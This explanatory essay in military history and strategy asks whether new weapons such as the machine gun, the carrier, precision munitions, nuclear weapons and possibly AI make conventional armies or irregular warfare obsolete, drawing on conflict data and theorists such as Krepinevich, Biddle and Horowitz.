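# Do transformative military technologies displace conventional forces and irregular warfare?

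## What would it mean for a new weapon to displace older kinds of war?

A few military technologies, such as the bomber, the nuclear weapon and the precision-guided weapon (a bomb, missile or shell that steers itself or that someone steers to its target), expanded what armed forces could do so much that officers and writers expected older ways of fighting to die out. Some people now expect the same of advanced artificial intelligence. The prediction is sometimes that large armies, navies and air forces will become unnecessary, and sometimes that lightly armed rebels and terrorists will no longer have a chance of winning. Testing either prediction requires specifying which kind of war is meant and which of several outcomes would count as making it obsolete.

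### Conventional and irregular war

Conventional forces are regular armies, navies and air forces that fight with non-nuclear weapons. Russia and Ukraine have fought mainly with such forces since 2022, using infantry, artillery and drones along a long front line. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), defines a regular force as one whose members answer to a responsible commander, wear a sign recognisable at a distance, carry their arms openly and follow the laws of war.

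Irregular warfare is armed struggle by or against groups that avoid open battle with a regular army. Most of these groups wear no identifying sign and do not carry weapons openly, since either would give them away. An insurgency is an organised armed rebellion that relies on hiding among civilians or in difficult terrain, as Nepal's Maoists did from 1996 to 2006. Its usual method is guerrilla war, in which small bands ambush and raid, then withdraw before a stronger force can respond. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, trace the word "guerrilla", Spanish for "small war", to the resistance against Napoleon's armies in Spain, though the practice is far older. Terrorism is violence, mostly against civilians, that aims to frighten a wider public or its government for a political end. The best-known example is al-Qaeda's attacks on the United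 States on 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Insurgents often use terrorism alongside guerrilla war, but a terrorist group can also exist without an insurgency.

Official US doctrine defines conventional warfare by who fights (states) and with what (conventional forces), but it defines irregular warfare partly by its purpose, to "assure or coerce", and partly by its character, which is indirect, non-attributable or asymmetric. J.P. Clark, a retired colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, objects in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Irregular Warfare Is Not A Thing* that this wording leads to absurd results. The United States sent aircraft carriers to the Taiwan Strait in 1995 and 1996 to reassure Taiwan and coerce China. China had no carriers, which made the deployment asymmetric, so it meets the definition of irregular warfare. Sorting wars by whether one side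 avoids open battle solves this problem, but some wars are still hard to classify because they change kind partway through. Mao Zedong, for example, advised rebels to wear the state down with guerrilla war first and then attack it with a conventional army.

### Coercion and control

Coercion means making an opponent give in through threats or damage, without taking control of its territory. The United States attempted it with the carriers off Taiwan, without sending anyone ashore in China. Control means deciding who may move, act and rule in a place. The Allied armies that occupied Germany in 1945 had control. They ran courts, rationed food and decided who could travel and hold office.

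Control has so far required people on the spot. A state can use missiles to punish a government for refusing a demand, but not to check papers at a bridge or find out which household sheltered a rebel. Insurgents need control as much as governments do. According to Kalyvas and Balcells, the most effective rebels of the Cold War built a disciplined party that governed the territory it had "liberated" and drew recruits and supplies from it.

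Some uses of force serve neither coercion nor control. The 2011 US raid that killed Osama bin Laden, for example, did not pressure anyone into a concession or put anyone in charge of territory. A new weapon may therefore be very good at destroying things, good at coercion and almost useless for control, and whether it makes an army unnecessary depends on which of these its owner wants. A state that seeks only a concession may be able to do without soldiers on the ground, but ruling a country or installing a government that lasts is harder.

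### Four senses of "displacement"

A kind of war can disappear altogether, as colonial war did. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group whose records go back to 1946, keeps a category for conflicts between a state and a non-state group outside the state's own territory. In practice these were colonial wars, and by UCDP's count the last one ended in 1974, when Portugal's dictatorship fell and the country began to give up its African colonies. Colonial war ended because the empires broke up, not because a new weapon displaced it.

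A kind of war can also become rarer without disappearing. Kalyvas and Balcells sorted 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004 by the weapons each side used in the first year. They called a war conventional if both sides had artillery and armour, irregular if only the government had them, and "symmetric nonconventional" if neither did, as when militias fight over a collapsed state.

| How the civil war began | Wars begun 1944–90 | Wars begun 1991–2004 |
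|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Symmetric nonconventional | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |

Irregular wars also declined in absolute terms, from about 1.4 new wars a year to about 0.9, while new conventional civil wars rose from 0.6 a year to 1.6. But because irregular wars last longer than the other kinds, they made up a larger share of the fighting at any given time than of new wars.

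A kind of war can also be displaced if it continues but no longer decides anything. Kalyvas and Balcells, drawing on earlier studies, report that states routinely beat irregular opponents before the Second World War, and that afterwards insurgents increasingly forced a draw or won. Displacement in this sense would look something like the earlier period. Rebellions would still break out and governments would still have to send troops, but the political map would stay the same.

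Finally, a kind of war can survive in a changed form. Guerrilla fighters before the twentieth century were mostly local people defending their homes, with little doctrine or outside help. Their Cold War successors also hid, raided and avoided battle, but they had foreign training camps, party organisations and a shared literature on how to win.

In the strict sense, a new weapon displaces an older kind of force or war when the older kind disappears or stops mattering. Displacement is partial if the older kind only becomes rarer. A change of form is not displacement, but the two are easy to confuse because a battlefield can look empty when soldiers have had to spread out and dig in.

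### Battleships and horse cavalry

Particular weapons become obsolete, and the battleship is the standard example. Until about 1940 the major navies measured their strength by these armoured ships, whose heaviest guns could reach some 40 kilometres. Carrier aircraft could strike targets several hundred kilometres away. In November 1940 about twenty British biplanes armed with torpedoes or bombs disabled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* in the open sea, and in April 1945 American carrier planes sank the *Yamato*, one of the two largest battleships ever to sail. The United States kept a few battleships in reserve, used two to bombard the shore in the Gulf War of 1991, and retired its last one in 1992.

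Horse cavalry was displaced more gradually. It scouted, screened an army's movements, charged, and pursued beaten enemies. By 1914 the magazine rifle and the machine gun had made charges ruinous against prepared troops. Armies still kept their cavalry through the First World War because nothing else could exploit a gap in the enemy line at speed; the first tanks moved at about walking pace. Most armies gave up mounted regiments only when faster tanks, armoured cars and aircraft could do the scouting and pursuing, and the US Army did not abolish cavalry as a separate branch until 1950. Armies also continued to use horses for transport after the charge had become obsolete. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with some 600,000 horses, most of which pulled guns and wagons.

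In both cases a substitute took over the old weapon's work. After 1945, navies still fought for command of the sea, using carriers and submarines. Armies still scouted and pursued, and the US 1st Cavalry Division, which kept its name, fought in Vietnam with helicopters. Firepower had made cavalry vulnerable, but armies still needed it until a replacement arrived decades later.

Displacing a kind of war differs from replacing a weapon with a better one, because a kind of war arises from a dispute in which each side chooses how to fight based on what the other can do. In Kalyvas and Balcells's account, rebels who can match the state's heavy weapons fight it conventionally, and rebels who cannot will hide and raid. Unlike a battleship, which could not hide from aircraft, an outmatched army can take off its uniforms and go home with its rifles. If the state gains a much better weapon, the likely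 first effect is therefore to push its opponents out of conventional war and into irregular war.

The best theoretical reason to expect real displacement comes from the limiting case of the same scheme. Kalyvas and Balcells observe that if the gap in strength between state and rebels grows wide enough, no armed challenge appears, or the state suppresses it at once. They place advanced industrial societies in roughly that position. A stronger state can therefore mean more irregular war or none, depending on how far ahead it gets, and the scheme alone isn't enough to locate the turning point for any particular weapon.

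### What would count as evidence

The simplest evidence that a weapon has displaced a kind of war is that such wars become less common after the weapon arrives. This evidence is weak because the decline may have another cause. In the table above, irregular civil wars decline from 1991, the year precision-guided bombs became famous in the Gulf War. Kalyvas and Balcells attribute the decline to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which cost rebels Soviet money and training and their belief that revolution was coming. The details favour their explanation. Many of the new wars that were not irregular broke out in African states too weak to field a proper army, and in the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, where a national army had split into pieces that fought each other. Few of those governments owned precision-guided bombs.

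Better evidence would come from comparing states that have a weapon with similar states that lack it, to see whether the older kind of war fades first among the owners. The owners' spending is also informative. When navies stopped ordering battleships, that was credible evidence that they no longer thought the ships worth buying. If states with a supposedly decisive weapon keep paying for infantry, they presumably still see a use for it, although habit and the interests of the services can preserve an old branch for years, as happened with cavalry.

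The strongest evidence against displacement is a war in which one side has the new weapon, uses it freely and still loses, or wins only after an older kind of force has decided the war. A single success by an older kind of force is much weaker evidence. Italian cavalry charged Soviet infantry with some success in August 1942, but that doesn't show that cavalry had a future. Peace is the most ambiguous evidence, because the weapon may have deterred a war or there may have been no cause for one.

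Short trends are also unreliable. Kalyvas and Balcells point out that the world after the Cold War looked like a disaster to observers in 1992 and like a clear improvement by 2005. By 2008 they counted only five active civil wars, under a definition that requires at least 1,000 deaths in a single year.

### How much war there is now

That improvement did not last. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since the series began in 1946. It counts a conflict once fighting kills 25 people in a calendar year. Thirteen of the 65, the most since 1992, passed 1,000 battle deaths, the programme's threshold for a war. For 2024, Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) counted 61 conflicts and 11 wars in *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*.

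Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a yearly survey from the Peace Research Institute Oslo that uses the same data, attributes about 153,000 of these deaths to battles involving a state. Almost 76,500 more people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, mostly in Sudan, and about 14,500 in fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels. Rustad estimates that state-based conflicts killed more people in battle in the past five years than in the twenty years before 2021.

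Civil conflicts make up 57 of the 65, or nearly nine in ten. But the war between Russia and Ukraine, a conventional war between two states, accounted for at least 94,700 deaths, about 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths. The totals do not show how many of the 57 civil conflicts are irregular, because UCDP sorts conflicts by who fights and not by how. The conflict in Sudan, for instance, counts as civil, though the army faces a paramilitary force that storms and holds cities.

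Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record. *Global trends in armed conflict*, a separate count by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, shows a rise from three in 2024 to six in 2025. These increases are hard to reconcile with an older view, set out in The Broker's *War's evolution*, that interstate war became obsolete after 1945 through a combination of nuclear weapons, the balance between two superpowers and the spread of nationalism. That view may still hold for wars as large as the world wars, since most of the eight were much smaller, but it no longer holds for fighting between states in general. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists all eight: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Israel's separate conflicts in Syria and in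 Yemen, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis. Nuclear-armed states took part in seven of them, if one includes Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal.

The Houthis are on a list of states because UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, and the Houthis seized Yemen's capital in 2014. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Syrian rebels took Damascus in December 2024. So in half of the world's interstate conflicts in 2025, one of the governments had come to power through armed rebellion.

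## Why has one invention so often been expected to decide wars?

Predictions that a new weapon would end war, or at least make large armies unnecessary, go back well before aircraft and nuclear weapons. Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?* lists six examples that Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave in 2004: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. In Biddle's view, military thinkers overestimated all six. But the predictions rested on different arguments, some of which were better than the results suggest.

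### Dynamite, machine guns and torpedoes

Richard Gatling, who patented a hand-cranked machine gun in 1862, had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the American Civil War and come back wounded, sick or dead. He believed that disease killed more of them than battle did. In a letter printed in American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling and His Gun*, he recalled hoping that a gun with which one man could do the work of a hundred would "supersede the necessity of large armies". His reasoning assumes that the enemy doesn't get machine guns too. When both sides have them, neither can safely make such a large cut to its army, and the countries that fought the First World War mobilised roughly 65 million soldiers.

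Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, expected fear of destructive weapons to bring peace. National Geographic (2017) quotes a letter in which he told the pacifist Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He thought civilised nations would disband their troops once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. Hiram Maxim, who built the first fully automatic machine gun in the 1880s, held similar views, according to The Diplomat (2021). The First World War proved Maxim wrong, but it is a weaker test of Nobel's argument, because no weapon of 1914 could destroy an army corps in a second and soldiers could still survive by digging in.

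The machine gun helped armies win battles against opponents who lacked it. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns, artillery and modern rifles killed more than 10,000 Mahdist soldiers and lost fewer than 50 of its own. Europeans who took such battles as a guide to the next European war overlooked that every army in it would have the same guns.

The torpedo attracted people who hoped to help the weaker side. In the 1880s a group of French officers, the Jeune École ("young school"), wanted to build the navy around it. *French Torpedo Development before 1914* (Madsen, 2021) describes its appeal as a way for a weaker navy to challenge a stronger one, since a small, cheap boat could now threaten a battleship. The group's leader, Admiral Théophile Aube, became navy minister in 1886. Britain responded with searchlights, quick-firing guns and a new type of ship, the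 torpedo-boat destroyer, and kept building battleships. Torpedoes eventually helped make battleships obsolete, but the aircraft that used them at Taranto in 1940 flew from a carrier of one of the world's two largest navies.

Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer, in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, describe a tendency to assume that a new weapon is different in kind, devastating and decisive, especially if it comes as a surprise. They find that most new weapons in the century after 1914 disrupted the existing way of fighting for a time without replacing it. One likely reason for the optimism is that people judge a weapon by its early successes, which come before opponents have adjusted. Greenwood adds that people have always wanted a "silver bullet" because war is so brutal and expensive. The optimists are occasionally right, as in 1940, when Germany used tanks, aircraft and radios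 together to defeat France in six weeks, which surprised most German generals.

### The revolution in military affairs

The best-known modern theory of how weapons transform war began in the Soviet Union. In the 1970s Soviet officers noticed that American engineers were learning to combine long-range sensors, computers and guided missiles. One US research programme, Assault Breaker, aimed to use airborne radar to find Soviet tank columns far behind the front, then destroy them with missiles that released guided bomblets. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, warned that such non-nuclear weapons would become nearly as effective as nuclear weapons.

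Soviet theorists called a network linking sensors, commanders and long-range weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex". Krepinevich (2002) reports in *The Military-Technical Revolution* that they expected such a network to hit important targets across a whole country almost simultaneously. The front line would lose its meaning, quality would matter far more than quantity, and a defender who let the enemy strike first would find it increasingly hard to recover.

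Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit that compared American forces with those of rivals, and had followed the Soviet writings since the 1970s. His office at first saw them as an opportunity to worry Moscow, and concluded that the United States should invest more in the systems the Soviets feared. In 1991 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an officer on his staff, to assess whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich concluded in July 1992 that they were, but that the change had only begun. He compared the moment to the early 1920s, when armies had tanks and aircraft but had not yet learned to combine them.

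Krepinevich defines a military revolution as a fundamental change in how armed forces fight, which occurs when they build new technology into their systems and adopt new ways of operating and organising. The gain in effectiveness is often tenfold or more. He called this a "military-technical revolution", but readers kept equating the revolution with the technology, so "revolution in military affairs" became the usual name. The defeat of France in 1940 shows why the distinction matters. France had as many tanks as Germany, some of them better armoured, but spread many among its infantry, while Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions with radios, motorised infantry and air support.

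Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, identifies as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. Of these, siege artillery did the most to settle who ruled. Cannon appeared in significant numbers in the early fourteenth century, but for almost a hundred years besieged towns still usually surrendered because they ran out of supplies. From the 1420s, longer barrels, cheaper iron and better gunpowder allowed gunners to break down the walls. By 1442 the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on older kinds of equipment. Rulers who could afford siege guns subdued weaker neighbours and their own powerful nobles, which helped central government grow in France and Spain.

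But a revolution does not always give one side the advantage. Krepinevich observes that both armies in the American Civil War were slow to adapt to railways and rifled weapons, and neither gained much over the other. The United States and Japan both mastered the aircraft carrier before 1941, so neither dominated at sea as Germany did on land. Nuclear weapons were so obviously valuable that rivals soon competed to build them. His clearest example of a one-sided advantage is Germany's dominance in land warfare, which lasted from 1939 to 1942.

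The strategist Colin Gray doubted in 1996 that the United States could keep its lead for long. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, sets out his reasons. Opponents study whatever defeated them, so a method may fail the next time because it worked before. They also copy weapons, and do so faster when the technology comes from commercial industry. Forces that depend on information become vulnerable when someone interrupts it. Wirtz suggests that the theory was popular in Washington because politicians were cutting the armed forces after the Cold War and liked the idea that a smaller military could do as much.

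### Three American offsets

American planners had acted on a similar idea since the 1950s through "offset" strategies, which use superior technology to make up for an opponent's larger numbers. From 1953 the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet army, because the United States and its allies did not want to pay to match it. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, which made it harder to believe that an American president would answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

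In the late 1970s Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his head of research, William Perry, turned to guided weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft. This work alarmed Ogarkov. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a third offset, aimed at China and Russia. His deputy, Robert Work, built it around AI, autonomous systems and cooperation between people and machines. The label fell out of official use within a few years, but much of the work continued.

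The nuclear advantage lasted less than two decades. The advantage in guided weapons lasted longer, and the United States used it against Iraq in 1991. Iraq's army, however, was much weaker than the Soviet army Brown and Perry had in mind. Since NATO and the Soviet Union never fought, nobody knows whether either offset would have stopped a Soviet attack. American leaders evidently did not regard the offsets as a substitute for troops, because they kept more than 300,000 military personnel in Europe in the 1980s.

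### Offence and defence

Krepinevich was mainly interested in what a weapon does for the side that masters it. Offence-defence theorists ask how it affects attackers and defenders in general, including when everyone has it. They usually assume that greater mobility helps attackers and greater firepower helps defenders. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and that shifts in the offence-defence balance greatly affect the risk of war. If he is right, a weapon could make some wars rarer without giving any country a lead, because attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

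Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the theory on four developments: railways, improved artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology occasionally favours one side, but that leaders' perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. The tank is the standard example of an attacking weapon, yet Soviet commanders used tanks to help stop the German offensive at Kursk in 1943. Hitler wanted to expand Germany's territory well before anyone had shown what massed tanks could achieve.

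Lieber's criticism weakens the argument that a defensive weapon would by itself bring peace, though it leaves open whether weapons affect how wars go once they start. Blagden (2021) notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that the theory still influences policy, for instance in the worry that cyber weapons favour whoever moves first.

### Skill, money and know-how

In *Military Power*, Biddle (2004) gives a different explanation for why better weapons often change less than people expect. He argues that by 1914 firepower had already made it suicidal to move large numbers of soldiers in the open, and that later weapons mainly increased the distance at which exposure could kill. By 1918 the more capable armies had converged on a set of methods for reducing exposure, which he calls the modern system. Soldiers hide, take cover, spread out and advance in small groups under junior leaders,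 while other troops fire at the enemy to keep it from shooting back. Infantry, tanks and artillery cover one another's weaknesses, a practice known as combined arms. Defenders hold a deep zone instead of a single line and keep reserves for a counterattack.

Biddle tests the theory on two battles whose results were the opposite of what the equipment would suggest. In March 1918 a German force with few tanks and only a modest numerical advantage broke through a shallow British defence on the Somme. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. They failed to break through a deep and well-hidden defence, partly because their tanks advanced without enough infantry and artillery support. Biddle's statistical tests mostly agree with these cases, but they are less convincing because he had to use indirect measures of skill,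 since no large dataset records how well armies hide, disperse and coordinate.

Many armies cannot use the modern system well. It requires junior leaders who make their own decisions, which dictators may see as a threat, and a deep defence requires politicians to accept the loss of some territory. Technology matters a great deal in Biddle's theory, but mostly because armies that fail to learn the system suffer more as weapons improve, which widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. He explains the one-sided Gulf War of 1991 in the same way. Biddle (2023) argues in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* that the fighting there is better evidence of gradual adaptation than of a revolution.

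Biddle acknowledges that the theory covers only land battles between substantial forces, and leaves out guerrilla war, naval war and the bombing of civilians. He also acknowledges that it would fail if someone invented a system that could reliably find and destroy hidden, dispersed troops in any terrain, though in 2004 he saw no sign of one.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that who benefits from an innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. The cost is lower when a technology also has commercial uses. Reorganising is easier for forces that experiment, define their main task broadly and have not had decades to settle into fixed habits. Rich and established powers tend to keep their lead when an innovation is expensive but fits existing organisations, but they may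 lose it to newcomers when deep reorganisation is required.

The aircraft carrier required both money and organizational change. Britain pioneered it, but the United States and Japan made better use of it, and few other navies could afford one. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and operates. Horowitz found that older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, were less likely to adopt it than newer ones.

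In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that money and good organisation may still not be enough to copy an advanced weapon. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched the new type of battleship Britain had introduced with HMS *Dreadnought*, because German industry already had most of the necessary skills. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with a large budget and stolen technical data. The Gillis argue that this was because a modern fighter is far more complex. It has so many interacting parts, and so much software, that engineers need long experience to learn how to make them work together, and most of that knowledge is not in blueprints.

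China's later progress suggests that complexity delays imitation more than it prevents it. The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22, and China has since produced it in large numbers with Chinese engines. Outsiders cannot fully judge how well it compares with the F-22.

### Where the theories conflict

Krepinevich and Biddle agree that a weapon achieves little without suitable methods and organisation. They disagree about whether the methods that armies developed by 1918 still work. Krepinevich expected a change large enough to make existing doctrine obsolete, whereas Biddle expected skilled armies to absorb the new weapons by hiding and dispersing more carefully. The Gulf War does not show who was right, because Iraq's army lacked the relevant skills. A better test is a long war in which both armies have modern sensors and time to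 learn.

Biddle also disagrees with offence-defence theorists. If he is right, nobody can tell whether a weapon favours attack or defence without knowing how both sides fight. On the theorists' view, tanks and aircraft should have favoured the attackers at Goodwood, but they did not.

People disagree about how easily weapons can be copied partly because they have different weapons in mind. Gray treated the spread of military technology as a constant of history, while the Gillis argue that the most advanced weapons have become harder to imitate. A small drone made from commercial parts can spread within months, but a high-performance jet engine can take decades to develop. Horowitz and the Gillis disagree more directly about whether a rich state with adaptable armed forces but an inexperienced arms industry has a good chance of catching up, as Horowitz's theory implies.

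A lead can also disappear without any copying. Greenwood, drawing on the strategist Thomas Mahnken, points out that opponents who find a weapon too hard to imitate look for countermeasures. Britain could use destroyers to sink France's torpedo boats instead of building better torpedo boats of its own. Evidence that a weapon is hard to copy therefore does not show that it is hard to counter.

### Four conditions for a decisive weapon

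Together, these writers' arguments suggest four conditions that must all hold for a weapon to decide a war, though none of the writers proposed them as a set. The weapon must bring a large leap in capability, its owner must keep the lead long enough to use it, opponents must be unable to adapt, and military success must produce the political result the owner wants.

Germany's V-2 rocket was not a large enough advance in capability to decide the war. The Allies had no equivalent in 1944 and could not shoot it down in flight. But each rocket carried only about a tonne of explosive, and Germany launched roughly 3,000. British bombers dropped a greater weight of bombs on Dortmund in a single day in March 1945 than all the V-2s carried.

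HMS *Dreadnought* was a large improvement when Britain completed it in 1906. It had ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four. But Britain's lead was short, because Germany began building similar ships in 1907 and *Dreadnought* had made Britain's many older battleships much less valuable. How long a lead must last depends on the war. Germany's advantage over France in 1940 needed to last only six weeks, but its advantage over the Soviet Union ran out before Germany could win.

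Poison gas failed because opponents adapted. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres and opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. They had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap, and within weeks Allied soldiers had simple masks. Both sides used gas until the end of the war, but it never decided a campaign. The British writer Basil Liddell Hart still overestimated its future importance in 1925, as Regens and colleagues note. Krepinevich predicted that states would adapt to precision weapons in a similar way, with tunnels, decoys, mobility, electronic jamming and, in some cases, nuclear weapons.

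The political condition was not met in Yugoslavia. In April 1941 Germany and its allies defeated the Yugoslav army in less than two weeks, with only about 150 German dead. The Germans wanted a quiet country that would supply raw materials and need few troops. Instead, they faced one of the largest insurgencies in occupied Europe, and Communist partisans took power at the end of the war. Gray, following the American admiral J.C. Wylie, held that the man on the scene with the gun ultimately determines the outcome of a war. This claim is most plausible when the aim is control, as it was in Yugoslavia.

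French siege artillery in the fifteenth century came closer to meeting all four conditions, at least against rebellious nobles. Few nobles could afford comparable guns, and none could move or hide a castle. The king also had officials who could govern the places his army captured. The advantage over other kings, who could buy guns too, was temporary. By the early sixteenth century, Italian engineers were building low, thick, angled ramparts that artillery could not easily breach.

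A weapon can therefore be decisive against one opponent but not another. To displace a kind of war, it would have to meet the conditions against nearly everyone who might fight that way, and keep meeting them as those opponents adapted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to permit complete world domination, would have to hold against all rivals at once.

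Nobel's argument requires a different test because it does not depend on one side having a lead. He expected peace when both sides could destroy each other. This requires a weapon that neither side can defend against and leaders who would rather give up their aims than use it. No nineteenth-century weapon was destructive enough to test this, but by the 1960s the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals were.

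## Did nuclear weapons replace armies or prevent small wars?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, before it and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. If one state's lead in a weapon were enough to settle its disputes without an army, the United States should have been able to do so in those years.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The early American lead in nuclear weapons was smaller than most people believed. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, in September 1945, when the United States had enough material for one or two. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher stockpile figures than those the Department of Energy later declassified, but both series show a very small arsenal until 1948.

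| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

In 1948, assembling an atomic bomb also took a team of 39 people about two days, and only about thirty bombers could carry one.

War plans grew faster than the stockpile. A May 1948 plan called for dropping 50 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, and a December 1948 plan called for 133 bombs on 70 cities. A committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the larger attack and reported in May 1949 that it would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing quickly into western Europe and the Middle East.

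Meanwhile the Soviet Union installed communist governments across eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain to hint at a nuclear attack, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, until an airlift had shown that the Western powers could keep the city supplied. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

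America's nuclear monopoly is a weak test of nuclear coercion, because Truman never demanded that Stalin leave eastern Europe or face atomic attack. He had few bombs, his allies were within reach of the Soviet army, and Americans had just finished a world war. The monopoly is better evidence of how little nuclear weapons could do to control territory. Bombs could have destroyed Warsaw or Prague, but driving out the Soviet army and installing other governments would have required an army. Japan surrendered days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and a Soviet attack in Manchuria, but the United States still sent more than 300,000 troops to occupy it.

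The Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test, when the United States still had far more nuclear bombs than the Soviet Union. That advantage didn't deter North Korea from invading the South, or China from joining the war that autumn. The United States fought for three years without using a nuclear weapon, and its army grew from about 590,000 soldiers to 1.5 million.

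### Eisenhower's New Look

Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953 determined not to fight another war like Korea and worried that the cost of large armies would ruin the American economy. His policy, the New Look, was the first of the three offsets and relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation instead of extra troops. In October 1953, his administration directed the armed forces to consider nuclear weapons just as available for use as other munitions.

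The US Army shrank from 1.53 million soldiers and 20 divisions in mid-1953 to about 860,000 soldiers and 14 divisions in mid-1961. Much of the reduction would have followed the end of the Korean War anyway. At its smallest the army was still over 40 per cent larger than in 1950, so even the American government that relied most on nuclear weapons did not come close to replacing its army with them.

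The army tried to show that it could fight on a nuclear battlefield. From 1956 it reorganised its infantry into "pentomic" divisions, each with five battle groups of about 1,400 soldiers in place of three larger regiments. The groups would stay far enough apart that one bomb could destroy only one. They would come together to attack, then scatter again. This took the dispersal that Biddle describes in the armies of 1918 much further. But the division had too few radios and vehicles to coordinate such scattered units, its commander had too many subordinates to direct, and it was weak in conventional battle. The army began replacing it in 1962.

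Europeans also disliked the idea of defending their crowded continent with nuclear weapons. In a 1955 exercise called Carte Blanche, NATO air forces simulated exploding more than 300 nuclear weapons, mostly over West Germany. An estimated 1.7 million Germans would have died, not counting the effects of fallout.

By then the Soviet Union could also strike back. Maxwell Taylor, the army's chief of staff from 1955 to 1959, argued that an American threat to start a nuclear war over a minor attack was no longer believable, and that a president without enough conventional forces would have to choose between giving in and risking national destruction. John F. Kennedy agreed. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 he called up reservists, and within a year the army had grown by about 200,000 soldiers. He also expanded the special forces, because he expected Moscow to support guerrilla wars that nuclear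 threats could not stop.

### The stability-instability paradox

The stability-instability paradox is a more general form of Taylor's worry. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) credits Liddell Hart with stating it clearly in 1956, but it is usually associated with a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder.

Suppose two rivals each have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Neither can gain by starting a nuclear war, since the other would destroy it in return. Each knows this about the other, so neither believes that its rival would answer a border raid with nuclear weapons. By making the two safer from nuclear war, second-strike forces therefore make a small war less dangerous to start, because the attacker has to fear only a conventional response.

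The weak step in this argument is the assumption that small wars stay small. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, note that the political scientist Robert Jervis doubted this because an attacker could not be sure of controlling the situation. They also describe a model by Robert Powell in which using more conventional force improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of nuclear war. This risk can help the weaker side. Pakistan has a weaker army than India, but it can start a limited fight expecting the risk of nuclear war to deter India from using its full strength.

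Snyder and Powell give nearly opposite reasons for the same behaviour. In Snyder's account, small wars are tempting because escalation is unlikely, while in Powell's example, Pakistan is protected because escalation is a real risk. A small war between nuclear powers is consistent with both accounts, but it is evidence for either only if the two states would have fought less without nuclear weapons.

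### Kargil, Ukraine and the clash of May 2025

In early 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as local militants occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India retook most of the posts by July with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but ordered its forces not to cross the line. Estimates of the death toll vary so much that scholars disagree on whether to call it a war. The University of Alabama's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* mentions a figure as low as 352, while UCDP counts more than 1,000.

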